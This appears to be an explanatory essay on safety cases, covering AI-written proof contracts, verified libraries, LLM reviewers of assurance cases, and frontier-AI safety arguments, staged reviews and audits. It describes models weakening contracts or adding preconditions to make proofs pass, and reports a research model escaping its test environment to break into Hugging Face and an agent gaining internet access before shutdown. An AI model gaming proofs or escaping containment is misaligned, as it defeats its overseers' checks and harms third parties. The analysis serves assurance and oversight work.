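Rocq accepts a proof of either version. To prove the weak one, the model only has to give the list's final contents as *ys*. A `list_push` that did nothing or emptied the list would also satisfy this contract.

Accord's protocol can expose this mistake. For example, a program might create a list, add 1, add 2, remove 1 and then get the length. The function that counts the items has a precondition that the list holds at most 2,147,483,647, because a larger count would not fit in the C variable. If the contract for `list_push` guarantees only "some sequence", nobody can prove that the list is short enough, so the proof about the sequence of calls fails and the model has to strengthen the contract.

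But a slightly better contract could still be wrong. If it required only that the list become one item longer, a function that stored 7 when asked to store 5 would satisfy it and pass every check, including the proof about the length.

To catch this, the reviewer has to read the requirement that `list_push` adds the given value to the front, and then check that the postcondition specifies both the value and its position. The reviewer also has to read the definition of "the list contains", but doesn't need to read the proof. If that definition ignored the values and only counted the items, even the strong postcondition would guarantee very little.

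### A precondition that hid a defect

A precondition can be wrong in the opposite way, by requiring too much of the caller. Li and colleagues found an example in older code for SLH-DSA, another digital signature scheme. A program using this code has to choose an algorithm, which sets the required amount of random data to 16 bytes, and then supply the data. The library checks the amount.

The code also accepted these steps in reverse order. Before the program chose an algorithm, the required amount was zero, so the program could supply an empty block of data and pass the check. Choosing the algorithm then raised the requirement to 16 bytes without changing the data. The next function to use the data would read 16 bytes from an empty block.

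Accord wrote a precondition requiring the program to choose the algorithm first. This excluded the dangerous order from the case, much as the level-crossing proof excluded drivers who pass a red signal. The reviewer investigated why the order mattered, rather than approving the precondition as a reasonable duty of the caller, and found that the library accepted calls it could not handle safely. The library's developers fixed the fault in August 2026.

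Extra preconditions are a particular danger when a model is trying to finish a proof, because excluding the difficult inputs is often the easiest way to finish. Accord's instructions therefore require the model to explain why callers should guarantee any new precondition and which uses it would rule out. The model must also report a confirmed defect rather than write a contract that accommodates it. The final check is still the reviewers' own judgement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may miss an unjustified restriction.

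### Proofs for 123 libraries

A reviewer has less to read when the specification already exists. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, used existing specifications in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries.

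A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a limit. From the accounts by Li and colleagues and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), one of these proofs establishes roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, this test program exits normally, with no crash, reported memory error or failed assertion.*

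An assertion is a check that the programmer writes into the code. The proof is about the test program compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. It assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and models of the processor and the Linux operating system.

The project covered 239 test programs, or about two per library. The proofs don't cover library functions that no test calls. A function that returns the wrong answer without crashing can also pass, unless an assertion checks the answer. An assessor whose system uses one of these libraries should compare how the system calls it with how its tests do. The assessor should also check that the processor is the same, because compiling the same C code for a different processor produces a different program.

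The reviewer also needs to check which version of the library the proof covers. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. If Claude had to change the code before proving it, the proof does not apply to copies without that change.

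The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for a person to review, but Rocq checks them. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the test programs, the statement of the property, and the models of the processor and Linux. Anthropic is publishing some of these materials and has invited others to verify them.

A verified program can still fail in the parts that its proof doesn't cover. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a data-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, another proof assistant. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

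Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but `list_push` supports it. They also point out that language models can find real bugs by formalising code, even if the result does not show that the code is correct. The fixes in libexpat and SLH-DSA are valuable whatever an assessor thinks of the proofs.

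### Checking generated code against its source

CopilotVerifier takes its specification from a program that an engineer has already written in Copilot, a language for writing monitors. Monitors are programs that watch a vehicle or machine while it runs and react if something goes wrong. NASA uses Copilot on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot is unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant, and CopilotVerifier uses conventional provers rather than a language model.

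Copilot translates each monitor into C. An auditor would find it hard to tell whether the C program behaves like the original, so Scott, Perez and colleagues built a tool that proves that it does for each translation (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025). Proving the translator correct for all monitors would have taken much longer than the year or so they spent on the tool.

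The example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The proof follows the original program and the C program one step at a time. If they start a step in matching states and receive the same temperature, they must give the same commands with the same values and end in matching states. The tool also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only when the original would.

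While developing the tool, the team found several errors in Copilot's translator. For example, the sign of zero was 0 in the original language but 1 in the generated C.

Scott and colleagues want to use these results in a case that would convince a human auditor. The claim that a monitor is trustworthy needs two claims beneath it:

- **The monitor is valid.** It enforces the property that the engineers intended.
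- **The C program is correct.** It does what the monitor specifies.

CopilotVerifier supports the second claim, and when it succeeds it also produces an argument that the proof is valid. The first claim needs other evidence, because if the engineers had meant the heating to come on below 16°C, the tool would still prove that the C program turns it on below 18°C. But an auditor can check the number in a monitor a few lines long and leave the comparison with the C to the tool. Scott and colleagues describe the project as a first step towards generating the whole argument automatically.

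Someone should also read the conditions that such tools generate. Scott and colleagues illustrate one with the sum *x* + 42, which must not exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold. They require *x* to be less than 2,147,483,616, but the correct limit is 2,147,483,606, and a value between the two would meet their condition and still overflow. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the printed limit would be right for *x* + 32, but a prover given the wrong condition would not detect the error.

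### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also write and review the argument around the proofs. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies in which models wrote safety cases in GSN, sometimes by filling in standard patterns, or suggested defeaters for existing cases. It also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that more research is needed to show whether language models can do such work.

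Yu and colleagues tested four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as reviewers of assurance cases. Each model reviewed four published cases written by people, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief and one for part of a self-driving system. The reviews followed the four stages in the GSN standard, from understanding the argument to attacking it.

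The researchers tried three kinds of instructions. The first explained the task, the second added steps to follow, and the third also included an example of a human review. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated each review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The added steps made a large difference. Average informativeness ratings ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with the simplest instructions and from 1.1 to 2.05 with the other two sets. With the more detailed instructions, coherence ratings were usually close to 2 for three of the models and close to 3 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, followed by GPT-4.1, but Yu and colleagues concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

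In one good review, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" in the pump's safety case had no support, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The comment was useful, but a simple program can also find unsupported claims. The models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist and failed to list all the duplicate labels when asked, mistakes that such a program would not make. AdvoCATE, the NASA tool used for the inspection rover, checks for duplicate labels whenever an author saves a diagram.

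The models also gave each case a mark. Their average marks were fairly similar, but they agreed poorly on individual cases. The researchers measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The twelve values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and nine were negative, so an assessor could not have relied on the mark from any one model.

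All four models are now more than eighteen months old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The main gap in the study is that nobody had a complete list of the faults in the four cases, and a newer model would not fix that. The ratings describe how good the reviews seemed to a reader, but do not measure how many faults the models missed.

### When similar models write and review

If language models can write and review safety cases, a developer may be tempted to use one for each job. The assessor's question about dependency then applies to the reviewer as well as the evidence. Two models trained on similar text may misunderstand a requirement in the same way, and two copies of one model are even more likely to.

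Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes a wrong contract 5% of the time, and a second model that reviews the contracts misses 20% of the wrong ones. Then 1% of all contracts are wrong and pass the review. If the second model tends to share the first one's misunderstandings and misses 80% of the wrong contracts, 4% of all contracts are wrong and pass, so the review catches only a fifth of the errors.

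Using models from different companies may help, but the low agreement in Yu and colleagues' study does not prove that such models are independent. That result was about marks, and two models can give a safety case different marks while overlooking the same hazard.

Rocq does not process the requirement itself, so it can neither repeat nor correct a model's misunderstanding of it. A person has to make that correction. In Accord, the reviewers who do this see the proposed preconditions together with the model's justifications, and a fluent explanation can make a bad precondition look sensible. Reviewers could guard against this by reading the requirement and noting what they expect the contract to guarantee before they open the model's version.

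Developers could also test their reviewers, whether people or models. They could weaken some contracts on purpose, as in the `list_push` example, keep the ones for which every proof still succeeds, and mix them in with the genuine contracts. The share of weakened contracts that the reviewers find would be a better measure of the review's quality than the hours spent on it.

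## Frontier AI models, where no full formal model exists

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Accord can write a contract for a function that adds a value to a list, but nobody has written one for a model that answers questions on any subject and carries out long tasks on a computer, so safety cases for frontier models have to rely mainly on tests and expert judgement.

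*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described how such a case might look. By then four companies had published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each requires. A safety case covers a single system in a particular setting. Its author can draw on the framework, but also has to explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

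In their example, the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and anyone with a free account can use it. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

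### The inability argument in steps

The example uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. This argument has a great advantage over others because nobody has to know what the model is inclined to do.

Suppose a developer wants to use this argument to release an imaginary model, and the harm is a catastrophic cyberattack. We can borrow a red line from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model crosses it if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing the work. The argument then needs six claims, and most of the evidence is of kinds that Buhl and colleagues list:

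| Claim | Evidence | The assessor's strongest question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has found the ways the model could contribute to such an attack | A report on the search for risks, checked by outsiders | Who looked for ways that are not on the list? |
| 2. Each of them requires an ability beyond the red line | The judgements of named experts | What could a skilled attacker do with a model just short of the line? |
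| 3. The model lacks that ability | Test results with the test scripts, and a report from outside testers | Did the model fail because it can't do the task, or because the testers stopped too soon? |
| 4. It will not gain the ability while the case is in force | A forecast of gains from prompts, tools and extra training | Who is watching for the point at which the case expires? |
| 5. The public will get the system that the testers examined | Records of the version, its tools and its access rules | Will users have tools that the testers lacked? |
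| 6. If claims 1 to 5 are true, the risk is below the limit | Mostly expert judgement | Where does the number come from? |

Claim 3 has the most evidence, but even a long run of failed attempts can't rule out a low success rate. If the model fails a realistic attack task 300 times out of 300, the arithmetic used for Nimrod's flying hours lets us be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the model would still fail all 300 tests about 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The testers should therefore say how many attempts a real attacker could make. They should also say how the model failed, because a model that never gets past the first stage of an attack is more reassuring than one that fails at the last.

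Claim 2 is harder to test. The red line describes a model working alone, but a criminal group can supply guidance and use the model only for the parts the group finds difficult. Experts may disagree about how much that helps, and an experiment to settle this would have to measure people working with the model as well as the model alone.

Claim 6 is the weakest. Failed tests, however many, cannot support a figure like one in ten million per year without assumptions about how many people will attempt an attack, how often a successful attack kills, and what attackers could have done without the model. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and do not claim such a case would be sound. A careful developer could probably defend a more modest conclusion, for example that the model adds little to what attackers can already do.

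### When the model has the ability

Claim 3 is false for OpenAI's Astra model. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the red line used above. An inability argument therefore can't support releasing Astra where cybersecurity ability is the concern, however good the evidence for the other five claims.

The developer then needs a different argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing either that effective safeguards are in place or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

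An argument from safeguards has more parts that can fail. The developer has to show that filters recognise dangerous requests, that staff respond to warnings, and that both will still work after attackers have studied them, which past success does not guarantee.

The argument that the model will behave well is harder still. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a case for a hypothetical model trained through a game in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. The case depends on four claims: the model has become good at the game, being good at it implies being mostly honest, the model will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The second and third claims are about how a trained model behaves in general, but testers can only sample its behaviour. The paper lists open problems that would have to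 be solved before the argument could be convincing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate over frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI turned to safety cases after one of its research models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

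OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

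On 18 November the company described its current process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what the company relies on at each stage:

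| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection | Evidence before this stage or during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | Continual tests of the isolation |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring | Tests of its behaviour, some of them replaying records of past programming work |
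| Public release | Open to individuals and organisations | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

The scheme resembles the staged review of reactors, but an AI model is already running during the research stage and can do harm then, unlike a reactor that exists only on paper. The Hugging Face break-in happened at that stage, before any review for staff use or release would have occurred. This is a good reason to demand a case before training continues, as OpenAI proposed in September.

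The reviewers are also less independent than a nuclear regulator. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November account describes the same roles for the group and the committee. They may do the job well, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model.

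A safety case includes a written argument for why the completed tests are enough. A committee could review a list of those tests without anyone having written that argument. An outside assessor would need to read the argument to find out whether OpenAI has a safety case or only a review.

### What systematic hazard analysis adds

Claim 1, that the developer has found the ways the model could contribute to harm, depends on how people searched for them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the companies' frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic method.

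STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is such a method. Its handbook is by John Thomas and Nancy Leveson, the critic who blamed safety cases for the Nimrod accident. Instead of asking which component might break, the analyst asks how each command in a system could become dangerous, even with every component working as designed. Mylius applies it to an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness that helps with research inside an AI company:

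1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. One loss is the theft of valuable code, and one hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the agent must not send sensitive data outside.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands, to whom, and what information comes back. It includes people and software as well as the model.
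3. For each command, ask what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. For each dangerous answer, work out what could cause it.

One of the commands is the developers' order to shut the agent down. In the third step, Mylius finds that the developers might fail to give this order while data is leaving, give it when nothing has happened, give it too late, or keep the system off long after dealing with the problem. Keeping the system off too long mostly reduces the company's productivity, while a late shutdown is linked to 12 of the 18 hazards in the analysis.

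A late shutdown is a realistic concern. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. A safety case with only the claim "staff can stop the job" would have been accurate, but an analyst following STPA would also have had to ask how late the order to stop could come, and then why it could be late.

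The same questions help with the inability argument. Take the command "test the model again", which claims 4 and 5 both depend on:

- **Nobody gives it.** Another team connects the model to a new tool and doesn't think of this as a change to the model.
- **Someone gives it wrongly.** The testers examine last month's version.
- **It comes too late.** The tests start after the public already has the new tool.
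- **It ends too soon.** The testers have three days and stop before they find the prompts that work best.

Each answer can become a claim in the safety case, with its own evidence. Mylius also describes a way to build these arguments from the results of the analysis. An assessor can then check for commands with no answers, which are visible gaps, as well as the length of the hazard list.

STPA need not take much work. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and the company estimated that finding them earlier could have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA can't show that the analyst has drawn every command or named every loss, and it gives no probabilities. Mylius took the list of hazards from an earlier threat model and focused on one. STPA therefore makes Claim 1 easier to review but leaves it open, like the insulin pump's list of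 hazards.

### Why formal support is thin

In the level crossing example, a short proof using an invariant settled the question about the formal model. A similar proof for a frontier AI model would need two things that nobody has.

One is a description of the network that a tool can analyse. In a sense the network is its own formal model, because its parameters define exactly what it computes, but its size makes it hard to analyse. The crossing had 12 possible states. A network with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, and many real prompts are far longer. No program can search them all. An invariant would avoid the search, but nobody knows of a short statement about a trillion parameters that implies anything close to "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack".

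The other is an agreed definition of harm. The crossing's claim became precise once the developer had defined "on" and "up". The same AI-written explanation of a security flaw may help an engineer repair it or a criminal exploit it. Any harm depends on what the reader does later, so a formula about the model's output can't capture it. Someone could prove a narrower property, for instance that the system never prints certain words, but the model could describe the same attack in other words. That property would be another weak contract, like the one that let `list_push` empty the list.

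The limit of one in ten million per year sets how rare a catastrophe must be, but doesn't specify which outputs would cause one.

### The parts that can be modelled

Most of the software around the model is ordinary, and so are its access control rules. Developers can describe both formally and sometimes prove claims about them.

Consider an invented release process. A version of the model is in research, in staff use or in public use, and its safety review is either current or out of date. It starts in research without a current review. Three moves are possible:

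- **Review:** the version passes, and its review becomes current.
- **Promote:** if the review is current, the version moves to the next stage.
- **Update:** engineers change the version, and its review goes out of date.

The claim is that every version in use outside research has a current review. A model checker finds a counterexample of three moves: review, promote, update. After these moves, the staff are using a version that nobody has reviewed since the update. All six states are reachable, and two violate the claim.

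The developer can fix this by making every update send the changed version back to research. Then only four states are reachable, and the claim holds in all of them. An assessor still has to ask what counts as an update. If the release software doesn't treat a new tool as an update, the claim remains true in the formal model, but claim 5 of the inability argument fails. "Passes" is also only a symbol here, like the conditions in Rushby's logic, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the reviewers read anything.

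Access rules suit formal tools even better. OpenAI gives only vetted users access to stronger abilities, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. The claim that nobody else can reach those abilities is much like Tokeneer's first requirement, that the door opens only for people with valid credentials. A proof could cover the software that checks the accounts, and it might now be practical because language models can write long proofs. It would not cover the separate claim that the vetting admits the right people.

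Some timing claims are also precise enough to model formally. OpenAI has a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers' programs don't each need their own way to stop. The delay after the order comes from stored permission checks, which engineers could represent in a model with clocks. A proof of the 35-second limit would be useful, but it would cover only the time after someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay came before that.

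### Long's objection

Long (2026) is a researcher at the University of York, where much of the work on safety arguments began. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, he argues that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because anyone who tries runs into unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they form and pursue goals.

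Long starts from the ordinary steps of assurance. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts they control. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for risks they can't influence. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering its intended use rather than deliberate abuse.

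A frontier model makes each step difficult. An agent can write new programs and send instructions to other agents, so the system may grow while it runs. A boundary around OpenAI's test environment would have left out Hugging Face, whose systems the model broke into. A safety case for a public model can exclude almost no operating conditions, because people can ask the model anything and deliberate abuse is one of the main dangers.

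A safety case has to support one decision about one system, which may require much less than a theory of agents. Engineers assess insulin pumps without a complete theory of the human body. For an inability argument, the developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do that holds whatever the model's goals are. Mylius's analysis treats the agent's trustworthiness as unknown and examines the people and software around it. If a boundary is too narrow, the engineers can redraw it and repeat the analysis.

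I find this reply convincing for models that are well short of the red lines. It is weaker for a model like Astra, because the limits have to come from safeguards that the model or its users may be able to defeat. It hardly works for the debate argument, because "Being good at the game implies being mostly honest" is a scientific claim about how trained agents behave, and Long says nobody yet knows how to establish claims of that kind. His objection therefore grows stronger as models become more capable.

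### Who can assess such a case

Buhl and colleagues expect an independent reviewer to examine a safety case before it goes to the people who decide, such as a board or a regulator. So far, outside assessment of frontier models has depended largely on the developers' cooperation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes what is probably the most ambitious arrangement. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate the models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives assessors far better access than a published report would, and QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod case shows why access to the actual work matters. But OpenAI set up the arrangement itself, and the assessors lack a regulator's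 power to refuse a release.

The law is beginning to require more. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its act to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

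Illinois goes further with an act signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. However, auditors could confirm that a developer followed its framework without assessing whether the framework makes a particular model safe enough, which is what a safety case must show. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

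Somebody will have to decide who is competent to do this work. OpenAI supports two related California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It also wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements.

Better auditors may not be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule under which a company must halt development until auditors find its safety case convincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under great pressure to let progress continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. He adds that a rule about deployment would not stop someone from stealing a model that the company has decided not to deploy. He prefers direct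 limits, such as barring AI models from AI research until they are six months old.

Westover's criticism is hardest to answer for models that have crossed a red line. For models that haven't, auditors can reach a principled verdict on at least some claims, including whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the public will get the version they tested. Auditors would also find it easier to refuse if they had fixed the grounds in advance, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation did for the Rolls-Royce reactor. For claim 3, the auditors and the developer could agree before testing how many attempts the model will get and how many successes would mean it has crossed the line.
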